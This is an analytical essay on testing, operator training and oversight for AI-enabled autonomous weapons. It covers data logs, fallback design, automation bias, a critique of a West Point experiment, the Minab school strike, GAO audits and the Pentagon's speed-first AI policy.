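Tests before fielding will miss some faults, because many of the most serious failures are very rare. The Department of Defense therefore recommends continuing to test autonomous systems after it accepts them. Its method uses data logs, user reports, regular trials in difficult conditions, and red teams that try to make the system fail. This takes staff and money, and an enemy who obtains the data could learn the weapon's weaknesses.

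A useful log for the munition would contain the image, the network's answer and score, the munition's position, the software version and any action by the monitor. Somebody also has to find out what the vehicle was, because a crew that sees an explosion on a screen may report a destroyed tank when the munition hit a tractor. Incident reports should include near misses, such as an attack that an operator called off. They must also lead to instructions that crews can follow, unlike the Patriot warning about "very long" run times.

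Even with good logs, analysts detect changes slowly. Suppose the network's error rate doubles from 1 to 2 percent. In 1,000 encounters with known answers, analysts would expect 20 errors instead of 10. If they raised an alarm at 16 or more errors, they would detect the change about 84 percent of the time. If the rate had not changed, they would still have about a 5 percent chance of raising a false alarm.

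Weekly updates may not leave enough time to record 1,000 relevant encounters with each version of the network. An armed force that records 500 a week would replace each version halfway to that total. Even if a version made no errors in those 500, its true error rate could be 0.6 percent. Pooling the results of several versions would give a larger sample, but could hide a fault that began with the latest one.

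After every update, developers can rerun the old tests. They can also let the new version process images in the background while the old one still controls the weapon, and have people examine the cases where the two disagree. They can then give the update to a few units first. These steps do not replace a new legal review when an update requires one. If developers leave the fallback and its limits unchanged, as on the X-62A, the evidence for those parts remains valid from week to week.

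A munition usually destroys its log when it explodes. Just before impact, it could transmit one picture of the target and the network's output. A 20-kilobyte record would take 1.6 seconds to send over a link that carries 100 kilobits a second. A second drone could also film the strike, or engineers could fit a recorder strong enough to survive, though that would add weight.

Jamming stops strike records from being transmitted, and smoke can hide a strike from another drone. The surviving records would come mostly from easy conditions, so an error rate calculated from them would probably be too low. Analysts should count the missing records for each kind of condition and not assume that those strikes went as well as the others. Trials with recoverable, explosive-free munitions can fill some of the gaps.

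### When breaking off is dangerous

A fallback that is safe on a test range can be deadly in combat. Lockheed Martin has tested missile-evasion software on the X-62A with pilots aboard who could disengage it, according to The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026). If a safety trip interrupted a hard turn away from a real missile, the aircraft might become easier to hit. Gray told The Air Current that after a trip "things still look like they're going bad initially". Singletary and colleagues also report that the aircraft lost speed rapidly in some of their tests, which could be fatal in a fight.

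A lost radio link creates similar problems. If munitions always fly home when they lose contact, an enemy can turn back an entire attack with a jammer or follow them to their crew. If they circle until contact returns, they may run out of power over a town.

Engineers can answer much of this objection by designing the fallback for the mission and testing it under attack and jamming. If the commander had approved it before launch, the munition could continue its search after losing contact, then crash in a preselected empty field when the time allowed ran out. Losing it would cost money, but nobody is aboard. For a crewed aircraft, the armed force could set wider limits in combat than in training, accepting more strain on the aircraft to escape a missile. In both cases, people would set the limits before the flight, and the network could not change them.

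Holding fire is a less convincing fallback for defensive weapons, because it can also kill people. If a ship's interceptor breaks off whenever its network detects something unfamiliar, a new type of missile may get through. The fallback could instead be a hand-written rule to fire at any object that approaches above a certain speed on a collision course. Radar can measure both, but a friendly aircraft might also meet those conditions, so testers would have to compare the risks of firing and holding fire.

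## Can trained operators make up for what they cannot see?

Trained operators can partly make up for a network's opacity. If testers have found that a munition mistakes buses for armoured vehicles at dusk, its crew can learn not to launch it at dusk, even without knowing why the network fails. An operator who can see the target and has time to think may also catch a mistake that nobody predicted. But instructors can't teach operators about failures that nobody has found, and many operators get too little information, or get it too late, to correct the machine. In experiments, some people resisted a machine's bad advice much better than others, but it is not clear from these experiments how much training can improve that resistance.

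### What crews need to learn

The 2023 Political Declaration on military AI, quoted in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), asks states to train both the people who use military AI and those who approve its use. Both groups should understand a system's capabilities and limitations well enough to judge when to use it and to reduce automation bias, in which people follow a machine's advice when it is wrong. A May 2025 draft from the UN talks on autonomous weapons also called for measures against automation bias. Neither passage mentions the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice when it is right. The declaration's training provision doesn't specify a syllabus, number of hours or examination, and the US directive on autonomous weapons leaves the content of training to the military services.

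For the hypothetical loitering munition that searches farmland for armoured vehicles, a course could cover four things:

| Subject | Example for the munition | How an instructor could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Operating envelope | Open farmland, no falling snow, vehicles 300 to 2,000 metres away | Crews sort planned missions into permitted and forbidden ones |
| Known failures | The network often labels tractors with raised loaders "armoured" | Crews predict the network's answer to recorded images before seeing it |
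| Signs of trouble | The label keeps switching between "armoured" and "civilian" | Crews stop a replayed flight at the point where they would step in |
| When to override | Break off if nobody can confirm the vehicle in time | Crews receive right and wrong advice in random order |

General education about AI doesn't replace training on a specific weapon. West Point, the US Army's officer academy, says that all its cadets develop core skills in working with AI and computing tools. A cadet who has learned how networks train on examples may still not know that a particular munition has trouble with tractors.

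US Navy pilots keep their hands off the control stick while a catapult launches their F/A-18 from a carrier, because the flight computer sets the aircraft's angle better than they can. Under the flight manual, they must "remain out of the loop" but monitor the launch closely. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, uses this example to argue that putting a person in control does not automatically make a machine safer. The Navy can give this firm instruction because engineers understand the physics of a launch and launches vary little. Nobody could write an equally firm rule about when to override a recognition network in a town where it has never been used.

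The value of training also depends on how a network's errors are distributed. The two invented networks from the discussion of testing both err 1 percent of the time. Network B errs only when a low sun shines over snow. Once testers have discovered this, crews can avoid all of its errors by not flying in those conditions, which rules out 1 percent of their flights. Network A errs at random, so no rule about conditions would help, and the crew would have to recognise each wrong answer as it appeared.

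### When the operator and the network disagree

Suppose an operator and the munition's network both examine a vehicle that is equally likely to be armoured or civilian. The operator is right with probability a, the network is right with probability m, and their errors are independent. If they disagree, the chance that the network is right is

m(1 − a) / [ m(1 − a) + a(1 − m) ]

This is more than one half whenever m is larger than a, so the operator should believe whichever is more reliable in the current conditions. On a clear day, the operator might be right 80 percent of the time and the network 95 percent, so the network would be right in 83 percent of disagreements. In haze, the network might drop to 60 percent while an operator with a better camera stays at 80. The network would then be right in only 27 percent of disagreements.

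Calibrated trust means relying on a system as much as its reliability in the current conditions warrants. An operator who knows only the network's average score can't do this. Air Force Times repeats Pentagon figures that Bloomberg published in 2024 for Maven, the targeting software US forces later used in the 2026 war with Iran. Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, but its rate fell below 30 percent in conditions such as bad weather. The software may have improved since then, but the figures still illustrate why a crew needs separate accuracy rates for fog and clear weather.

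Even if the network is more likely than the operator to be right, that is not always enough to justify an attack. If the network classifies a vehicle as armoured, the operator disagrees, and the network has an 83 percent chance of being right, an attack would still carry a 17 percent chance of destroying a civilian vehicle. A commander could therefore order crews to break off the attack after any such disagreement and accept that some tanks will escape.

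The formula also assumes that the operator and the network make errors independently. If both watch the same blurred thermal video, the same camouflage may fool both, and an operator who has already seen the network's answer may no longer judge the vehicle independently.

### Trusting too little and too much

Armed forces made both mistakes long before deep learning. In July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. By the usual account of the US Navy's inquiry, the ship's combat system, Aegis, correctly recorded the aircraft's altitude and transponder signal but did not identify it as an airliner. The crew expected an attack and mistook the climbing airliner for a descending fighter. Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis correctly identified the airliner and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this, but that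 probably overstates what the system did.

In 2003, the opposite mistake occurred when Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three aircrew. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) attribute these shootdowns partly to faults in the Patriot's automatic tracking and in its system for telling friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles. Established practice also favoured the automated settings.

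Training crews simply to distrust machines might have helped the Patriot operators, but it would have prepared the Vincennes crew badly, because their machine's data were right. Crews need to know which outputs to trust in which conditions, and they need procedures that let them act on that knowledge. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares Army and Navy air defence with accidents involving Tesla cars and airliners, and recommends changes to design and organisation as well as training. The Patriot case supports this recommendation, because a well-trained operator can do little if the unit routinely leaves the decision to the machine.

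### The West Point experiment

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues invited 529 West Point cadets to take an online test in return for a tiny bonus in a compulsory international relations course. The 236 who completed it had to decide whether pictured aircraft were friendly or enemy from the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wingtip and tail. The researchers compared them with 702 members of the public who had taken the same test in 2022 as part of a larger survey in nine countries. All 702 were 25 or younger and had attended university.

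Participants first practised on five aircraft, with no time limit, and learned after each one whether they were right. They then had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten more, five easy and five hard. In most rounds, they then received advice and could change their answer. In the others, they received no advice and could not change it. The study described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, which had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested. The researchers randomly chose the type of adviser, the description and whether the advice was correct.

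Cadets changed 6.5 percent of their answers and the public changed 11.6 percent. The paper's summary tables list higher figures, 14 and 23 percent, with no explanation for the discrepancy, but by either count the cadets switched only a little over half as often as the public. The description of the adviser affected the cadets more. They changed 8.5 percent of their answers when it was described as well tested and 4.6 percent when it was described as still being tested, while the public changed 11.7 and 11.4 percent. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made little difference to the cadets.

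To measure errors, Kahn and colleagues used the easy rounds, in which participants could check every feature for themselves:

| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Easy rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Counted as algorithm aversion | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Estimated chance of following wrong AI advice, after statistical adjustment | 8.3% | 18.2% |

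The paper describes the 3.9 and 9.0 percent figures as covering only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but the number of rounds doesn't fit that description. Four of the nine versions of a round included AI advice, so 236 cadets with five easy rounds each would have received it about 524 times. The table's count of 516 is close to that, so it seems to include every easy round with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong. If the advice was wrong in about half of those rounds, cadets followed wrong advice about 8 percent of the time and the public about 18 percent, which is close to the adjusted estimates in the last row.

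The figures for algorithm aversion seem to have a more serious problem. The AI would have been right in about 258 of the cadets' rounds, and the paper counts 229 of these as rejections of correct advice. But cadets who scored 77 percent in practice must usually have given the correct answer before the advice arrived, so they usually had nothing to reject. The figures therefore don't support the paper's conclusions that both groups rejected good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice, and that cadets were no better than the public in this respect.

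### Was it the training?

Cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public, a large difference, though it is based on only 20 cadet errors. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI help explain it. They acknowledge that they cannot prove this because people were not randomly assigned to West Point.

A simpler explanation is skill at the task. There were only two possible answers, so guessing would score 50 percent on average. The public scored 52 percent in practice, so many of them were apparently guessing. People who are guessing lose nothing by taking advice, and they gain if the adviser is even slightly better than chance. By the formula for disagreements, they can be right to switch when a cadet who is right 77 percent of the time should not.

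Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, age, sex, trust in AI and knowledge of AI, and still found a clear difference between the groups. But five practice questions are a crude measure of skill. Someone who guesses every time has a 19 percent chance of getting at least four right, so the adjustment probably removed only part of the effect of skill. In the same analysis, people with more background in AI were no less likely to follow wrong advice. This counts against the idea that AI education protected the cadets, although the comparison between West Point and the public may already have included some of the effect of that education.

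The groups differed in other ways. The cadets were all at one American academy, whereas the public sample came from nine countries. Men made up 72 percent of the cadets and 43 percent of the public. The cadets also took the test three years later, when AI was more familiar. Kahn and colleagues reply, fairly, that recognising an aircraft's wings doesn't depend on knowing the latest technology, but attitudes to AI advice may well have changed in those years.

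The cadets' response to the "well tested" description is also weaker evidence of calibrated trust than it appears. Operators should put more trust in a tested adviser, but in this experiment the description had no connection with whether the advice was right, so responding to it could not make the cadets more accurate. Their response showed that they listened to a claim about reliability, but not that they could detect an error. If a manufacturer had tested a munition extensively in summer, the same habit could lead a crew to trust it too much in snow.

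Kahn and colleagues call their results the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. The earlier military studies they cite dealt more with attitudes, and found that participants trusted AI in theory but were cautious about its use and oversight. No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned serving crews to a course on a particular network's weaknesses and then measured how often they accepted its mistakes. Such an experiment would also have to give crews correct advice, because a course could reduce wrong attacks simply by teaching them to reject all advice.

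It would also have to test how people respond when the machine gives no alert. Automation bias includes errors of omission, in which people fail to act because no alarm sounded. The West Point test could not measure these errors, because participants who received no advice had no chance to revise their answers.

### A little knowledge of AI

The larger survey behind the public sample covered about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Horowitz and Kahn scored each person's background in AI on knowledge, familiarity and experience. They estimated that people with the lowest scores would change their answer on an AI's advice 20 percent of the time. The figure rose to 25 percent for people with a little more background and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which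 beginners learn enough to feel confident before they learn what can go wrong.

If that interpretation is right, a short course could increase automation bias. CSIS reports that Ukrainian crews need a day or less to learn autonomous drone functions, which may be long enough to learn the controls but not how the functions fail. The survey doesn't establish that short courses have this effect, because it compared different people and did not follow anyone through a course. Only 25 participants answered both of its knowledge questions fully correctly, so very few had expert knowledge. Changing an answer was also not necessarily a mistake, since the advice was sometimes right. Among people who had done badly in practice, those with more background in AI made better use of the advice. When it affected whether they were right, they ended up with the correct answer nearly 70 percent of the time,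 compared with about 50 percent for those with little background.

Skill at the task may be more practical to teach. People who misidentified every practice aircraft later changed their answers on AI advice more than 25 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for those with perfect practice scores. A munition crew that regularly identifies vehicles without the network would have a better basis for contradicting it. Such training wouldn't require any theory of neural networks, and armies have taught vehicle recognition for generations.

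A more reliable network can be harder to supervise. A research review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people make more automation-bias errors with an aid that is consistently accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. If a network is wrong once in 100 strikes, an operator who has watched 50 strikes has a 60 percent chance of never having seen it fail. Instructors can show 50 recorded failures in an afternoon, but if every second example is a failure, trainees may learn to override too often. Trainees should probably also see long, realistic sequences in which the network is nearly always right.

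### Minutes per target

Even a skilled operator needs time to check a system's recommendations. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports on a hearing of the US Congress's Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission on 16 September. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, testified that AI had cut decision times in Ukraine from hours to minutes. She questioned whether someone supervising several systems can recognise a bad recommendation in time, and said that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". Her concern is plausible, though it is a witness's opinion rather than the finding of an inquiry.

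US forces made extensive use of the Maven Smart System, which is planning software rather than a weapon, in the war with Iran. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that Maven combines radar signals, images and intercepted communications into one picture and suggests which unit should strike a target and how. Kahn and colleagues report that before 2026 an American corps used it to do with 20 people what had taken more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. In Iran, it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, according to The Decoder. One person reviewing all of them over 24 hours would have had 86 seconds for each, and 20 people dividing them equally would have had about 29 minutes for each. The number of reviewers and the time they spent are not public.

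On that first day, 28 February 2026, missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran. Airwars (2026), which tracks civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. Two officials cited in The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) said the US military's preliminary inquiry had concluded that the United States carried out the strike. In July, Associated Press (2026) reported that the government had neither released formal findings nor directly accepted blame. The inquiry was still unpublished on 23 October, when EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) described the role of AI as unresolved.

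Information about the causes therefore comes from leaks. The Chinese broadcaster CCTV (2026), citing a US news report of 19 September, said investigators blamed flawed intelligence, outdated images and overreliance on AI. The site had once been a military facility. An American analyst noticed in 2019 that it had changed, but recorded this in a system not linked to the main military intelligence database. Some staff at US Central Command had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Its maker, Palantir, replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in intelligence.

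If that account is accurate, the staff made an error of omission by taking the absence of a warning as a sign that the data were sound. The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people instead of AI, but the two accounts are compatible, because people decide how far to rely on software. Nothing so far suggests that a neural network misclassified an image of the school as a barracks.

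Training might have helped with part of this. Staff who knew that Maven did not check the age of its data could have asked for a comparison of old and new satellite images, which showed new walls and a separate entrance. It is unclear whether anyone did. But no course for Maven's users would have revealed the analyst's note in the other database, and staff with 86 seconds per target could not have ordered new comparisons for every target. The published evidence doesn't show how long anyone spent on the Minab target, so it can't establish that haste caused the strike.

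### Getting to know an opaque system

Operators may learn things from experience that no manual contains. Wood and Rebera compare a skilled operator to an animal handler, who senses from small cues what an animal is about to do without understanding its brain. They argue that operators can likewise get to know an opaque system, learn to notice when it is near its limits, and judge when to rely on it.

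Munition crews could learn to recognize some of a network's failures through experience. After many flights, an operator may notice that the network's label tends to flicker before a mistake, or that the network does badly near burning vehicles, even if no tester has listed either problem. That knowledge could protect civilians and help engineers decide what to test next.

But such intuition needs feedback. A dog handler works with the same dog every day and quickly learns whether a guess was right. A munition crew may see only an explosion and never learn what the munition hit, so it may grow more confident with each mistake it doesn't discover. Crews need reliable reports on past strikes, including those that others later found to be mistakes.

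Human judgement can also cover matters outside the network's task. Wood and Rebera describe a targeting system that correctly identifies an enemy soldier but misses the fact that he is bathing, which might give a commander a moral reason not to attack. Benk and Sokol's *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), a paper on AI advice in general, gives a related example. An AI correctly tells a hiker which path is shorter, but a storm is coming and the shorter path has no shelter. The hiker is right to trust the answer but still makes a bad choice, because distance is not the only thing that matters. Training in when to trust the network therefore covers only part of the job, since a commander deciding whether to launch at all has no known right answer to check against, as there is for each picture in a test of aircraft identification.

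Wood and Rebera treat judgement as a limited supply that fatigue and stress use up. They argue that commanders should avoid opaque systems unless doing without one would leave too little judgement for other critical decisions. During an attack on several fronts, for example, a commander might let such a system intercept incoming missiles. They add that a commander who has delegated tasks should end the day with almost no judgement left, since having more would mean they had delegated too much. This is meant to keep people using their own skills, but it leaves little reserve for a surprise, and exhausted people are bad at judging how tired they are. Wood and Rebera partly address this by having superiors take the decision away from subordinates who are unfit to make it.

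### After an update, or out of contact

An operator's intuition about a network can become outdated as soon as the network is retrained. In the US Navy and Air Force experiment, the 50 copies of a radar network were almost equally accurate at a familiar angle, but ranged from very poor to excellent at a steeper one. If an update had replaced the best copy with the worst, an operator who had learned to trust the network at the steep angle could have noticed no difference on ordinary flights.

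Crews therefore need to hear about each update before they fly with it. A useful notice would list the conditions in which test results had improved or worsened, with example images, and the conditions that nobody had retested. After a large change, crews could repeat the exercise of predicting the network's answers. If they did much worse than before, they would know that their old intuition no longer applied. With weekly updates, even a half-day refresher after each one would take about a tenth of a five-day working week, so an armed force may have to choose between fast updates and crews who understand them.

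Operators can use their training during an attack only if they can still send the weapon commands. Suppose the munition dives at its target for ten seconds. If the video arrives three seconds late, the order to break off takes one second to arrive, and the munition needs two seconds to turn away, the operator has four seconds to notice a problem and react. Supervising a second munition at the same time could easily take up those four seconds.

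An operator has no time to override a weapon once it is beyond radio contact. For those flights, instructors would do better to focus on planning than on overrides. Crews can practise comparing the weather forecast with the weapon's operating envelope, checking how old the map is, finding out which roads civilians use, and deciding not to launch.

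## Are these measures carried out?

In the United States, officials carry out some of these measures and have hardly started on others. The best public evidence is *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of ten military AI projects published on 14 October 2026 by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. Most of the organisations behind the projects had begun to set up oversight bodies. But some projects had no requirements that matched the Pentagon's guidelines, and some officials did not know whether anyone would monitor their system in use. The Pentagon has also cut the staff of its independent test office by about half and given a new board the power to waive many of the department's testing rules.

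### Ten projects out of 378

The auditors surveyed ten parts of the Department of Defense about one AI project each. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) lists the ten, which include all the main military services, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command and two intelligence agencies. The projects included automatic target recognition and agentic AI, meaning software that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, so the results cover more than weapons. By February 2026 the department had counted 378 AI projects, and its officials thought the real total was higher.

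GAO compared the projects with "Responsible AI", the department's approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. A May 2021 memorandum set out its six tenets, which stress oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, points out in NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) that the tenets are not rules: "It's a memo, right, at the end of the day". Answers about the tenets therefore don't show whether autonomous weapons went through the tests and senior reviews that Directive 3000.09 requires.

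Six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use. Testing is meant to find risks before a system is fielded, so the four teams that had identified none may be the greater concern, unless their projects were harmless or had barely begun.

Four officials said their projects' requirements were not aligned with the tenets. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) describes these as projects in which no requirement matched the tenets, though a project can lack such requirements without violating the tenets. Their absence still matters because contractors build what the requirements specify and testers check the product against them. If no requirement for the hypothetical loitering munition mentioned a data log, its maker would have little reason to include one.

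Seven officials said that someone would continuously monitor their system's outputs after fielding, and three did not know. Czyz told NPR that some projects were at an early stage, which may explain part of the uncertainty. But engineers have to plan early to put a recorder on a small weapon.

Ten answers are too few to establish how common any of this is. Even if GAO had chosen the projects at random, three out of ten would be compatible with a true share anywhere from 7 to 65 percent, and GAO warns against generalising from its sample. The survey ran from June to August 2025, so it cannot show the effect of the 2026 policies.

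Nine of the ten organisations had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or started to, and seven had taken steps towards carrying out oversight. Some also described obstacles. The Air Force respondent said that companies' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data and algorithms. Better contracts could reduce this secrecy. The Marine Corps respondent said the department's Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems.

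The office meant to help such teams is understaffed. In 2023 the department authorised ten posts for it, including one for an AI ethicist. By February 2026 it had filled three, and officials thought it unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. A council for sharing solutions between the services did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and officials in four organisations said working together would have helped them with problems they faced in those months. Of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for Responsible AI, 29 were unfinished in April 2026.

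GAO recommended that the department give the council a charter and deal with the staff shortage. The department agreed to both but had done neither by 22 October, according to NPR.

### Testing policy that suits slower weapons

An earlier audit, GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (December 2025), compared military policies for testing weapons of all kinds with four practices of leading companies. These companies involve testers early, test in repeated cycles, use digital twins (computer models that engineers keep matched to the real product), and ask users for feedback throughout.

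The Pentagon's policies for software and for urgent purchases included some of these practices, but the policies for the two purchasing routes that account for most weapons spending largely did not. The auditors also reviewed eight current programmes and did not find the practices in their key planning documents.

The missing practices are the ones a neural network needs most, although the audit was not about AI. One long series of trials near the end of development may be enough for an ordinary missile, which changes little after its tests, but developers may retrain a recognition network every few weeks. Testers who join late will also have had no say in whether the contract gives them access to the training images. The major programmes that GAO examined in 2025 were expected to take an average of about 12 years to deliver a first usable version, two years longer than in 2019.

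GAO made 13 recommendations. The department and the services accepted seven, partly accepted five and rejected the recommendation that the Navy require continuing input from users. The Navy plans only to recommend that programme managers invite fleet representatives to test-planning meetings. As of March 2026, GAO listed all 13 recommendations as open. The department and the Air Force expect to finish revising their test policies by the end of 2026, and the Army and Navy a year later.

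The audit also found that the delays programmes often blame on problems found in tests usually began with unrealistic plans. GAO therefore calls testing a "canary in the coal mine". If a munition's network fails in snow, cancelling the snow trials will bring the delivery date forward but leave the fault in place.

### A smaller test office

The military services test their own weapons. Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation over 40 years ago to check that they do so properly, after complaints that they tested too little and that Congress heard too little about the results. By law, the services must get the office's approval for their plans for operational tests of major weapons programmes.

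In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational testing office to shrink from 94 people to 30 civilians and 15 service members. According to Military Times (2025), Hegseth said an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a briefing dated 30 June 2026, examined the result. The office had added a technical director and a group for space and strategic warfare, but it had lost many of the staff who assessed individual programmes. GAO found that this reduced the office's capacity to oversee tests of 173 weapon systems. That averages almost four systems per staff member, including administrators, compared with fewer than two before the cuts.

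Former officials disagree about how dangerous the staff cut is. Those interviewed in Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025) expected weaker second opinions but perhaps no effect on safety. Others, in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*, thought the cut could speed up fielding but risked removing critical independent oversight. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, wrote to Hegseth that the decision "will cost service members’ lives" (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2025).

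Independent review matters more for deep-learning weapons than for most others. An outside reviewer can read and check a missile's arming rule in an afternoon, but with a neural network there is little to check except the tests themselves. Someone outside the service that wants the weapon has to ask whether the test images came from the same field as the training images, because the service has an incentive not to ask.

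### Speed as policy

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth signed an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Department of Defense. The strategy treats military AI as a race in which "speed wins". It lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" the department must eliminate where they delay fielding, and tells officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war". A Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute.

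Hegseth also wants the newest commercial AI models in use within 30 days of their public release. That deadline covers general-purpose models, not the networks in munitions. If it applied to munitions, testers who needed 6,000 independent trials to confirm a low false-alarm rate would have to complete 200 a day. They could do that with stored images, if they had enough independent ones, but not with test flights.

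Under the strategy, officials are to measure how quickly projects deploy AI, how much people use it and how it affects missions. Error rates are not on the list, although officials could count them as effects on missions. If project leaders report speed every month but errors only when asked, they will probably pay more attention to speed.

How much the board can change depends on where each rule comes from:

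| Requirement | Source | Who can set it aside |
|---|---|---|
| Independent approval of operational test plans for major programmes | Statute | Only Congress |
| Notice to Congress when the department waives Directive 3000.09 | Statute | Only Congress |
| Senior review of autonomous weapons | Directive 3000.09 | The deputy defence secretary, for urgent military need |
| Other test and certification rules | Department policy | The Barrier Removal Board |

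The first requirement gives little protection against faults in small, cheap drones if the armed forces buy them outside the major programmes. The second requirement is new. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a commentary on the annual defence law, explains that the department must tell Congress within 30 days of waiving the directive, in an unclassified notice that describes the weapon, the reason and the expected duration. This rule does not cover the other waivers the board grants, and the strategy does not require the board to publish them, so outsiders may not learn which tests a weapon skipped.

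The same law requires a standard method for assessing the department's AI models, but the method is not due until June 2027 and the assessments not until January 2028. The assessments must cover systems with at least 500 users a year. A munition with 200 trained operators would fall below that threshold, even though its mistakes could kill more people than those of an AI office assistant with 50,000 users.

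### The June memorandum and the new command

President Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026 asks agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and to make sure, with rigorous testing, that their AI is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) interprets the memorandum as a shift from cautious governance to fast adoption.

Two of its provisions could help with opacity. Contracts must prevent companies from materially modifying an AI system without the government's knowledge and approval, so a supplier could not quietly retrain a munition's network after the tests. The government would still have to work out whether a proposed update is safe. The defence secretary and the director of national intelligence also had 120 days to create a curriculum that covers the limitations of AI as well as its uses.

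Kane and Chaudhry (2026) object in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that the memorandum does not say which office is responsible for assurance and provides no money for it. This is slightly too harsh, because the memorandum names the officials who must write test methods and an assurance strategy. But it does not say who will carry out the tests, and much of the work depends on future budgets.

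In September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star officer. Vincent (2026) obtained an internal memorandum dated 30 November and reported on it in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The memorandum sets deadlines of 7 January 2027 for nominating a commander and 1 October 2027 for a first working version of the command. Congress would have to authorise the command, although the planners say Hegseth could delegate existing powers in the meantime.

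The command's mission is to "rapidly build and sustain" affordable unmanned weapons. The milestones Vincent describes cover guidance, legislation, the commander and new career fields for robotics, but not testing. The career fields could still improve training, because people who spend years with such weapons have more chance to learn how they fail. A single command could also collect failure reports from every service. But if it both buys and judges the weapons, it will need an independent tester as much as the services do.

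### Would waiting cost lives?

Supporters of faster fielding consider delay itself dangerous. In remarks published by Air University, Hegseth said that barriers, including those in testing, "are now treated as operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a spokesperson for the counter-drone task force as saying it would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat". The White House also says that AI can protect American troops and make attacks more precise, with less harm to civilians. If this is true, delays in approving a working weapon lead to deaths it could have prevented.

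This is a serious argument, and simple arithmetic shows what it depends on. Suppose a weapon would save s lives a month and testing would delay it by T months, so that waiting costs s·T lives. Let q be the chance that the weapon has a serious hidden fault, c the chance that the tests would find it, k the deaths the fault would cause each month, and m the months before anyone noticed it in use. Testing then saves more lives than it costs if

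q·c·k·m > s·T

In an invented example, a new weapon would save two lives a month and testing would delay it by three months, so the delay would lose six lives. If a fault in the weapon would kill five people a month for six months, and the tests would find it four times out of five, testing would save more lives than the delay loses only if the chance of such a fault is above 25 percent. Engineers could probably show that the chance is far lower for a conventional bomb with a well-understood fuse, but nobody can estimate it well for a neural network used in a new place without tests.

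The calculation leaves out the law, which bars a state from using a weapon that nobody can direct at lawful targets, however many of its own soldiers the weapon would save. The calculation also leaves out the option of limited use. An armed force could field the munition at once over empty ground, where a recognition error would harm few civilians, and keep testing it for use near villages.

The strategy's alternative to long tests is "continuous field experimentation", in which operators use new AI, report back "within days not years" and receive updates faster than the enemy can adapt. Combat reveals things that tests miss, because no test range can combine a real enemy, real weather and exhausted crews. Combat can also provide a large sample. Kane and Chaudhry report 13,000 American strikes in 38 days of the war with Iran. If an error never appeared in 13,000 independent and fully checked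 strikes, the rule of three would give 95% confidence that its true rate was below about 1 in 4,300.

But analysts would have to check the strikes fully, which is hard in enemy territory. Almost eight months after the strike on the school in Minab, AI's role in it was still publicly unresolved. If investigators need that long to understand such a deadly attack, analysts are unlikely to notice that a network sometimes mistakes a tractor for a tank. A fault in combat may also kill civilians before anyone detects it, whereas a failed trial on a range costs money.

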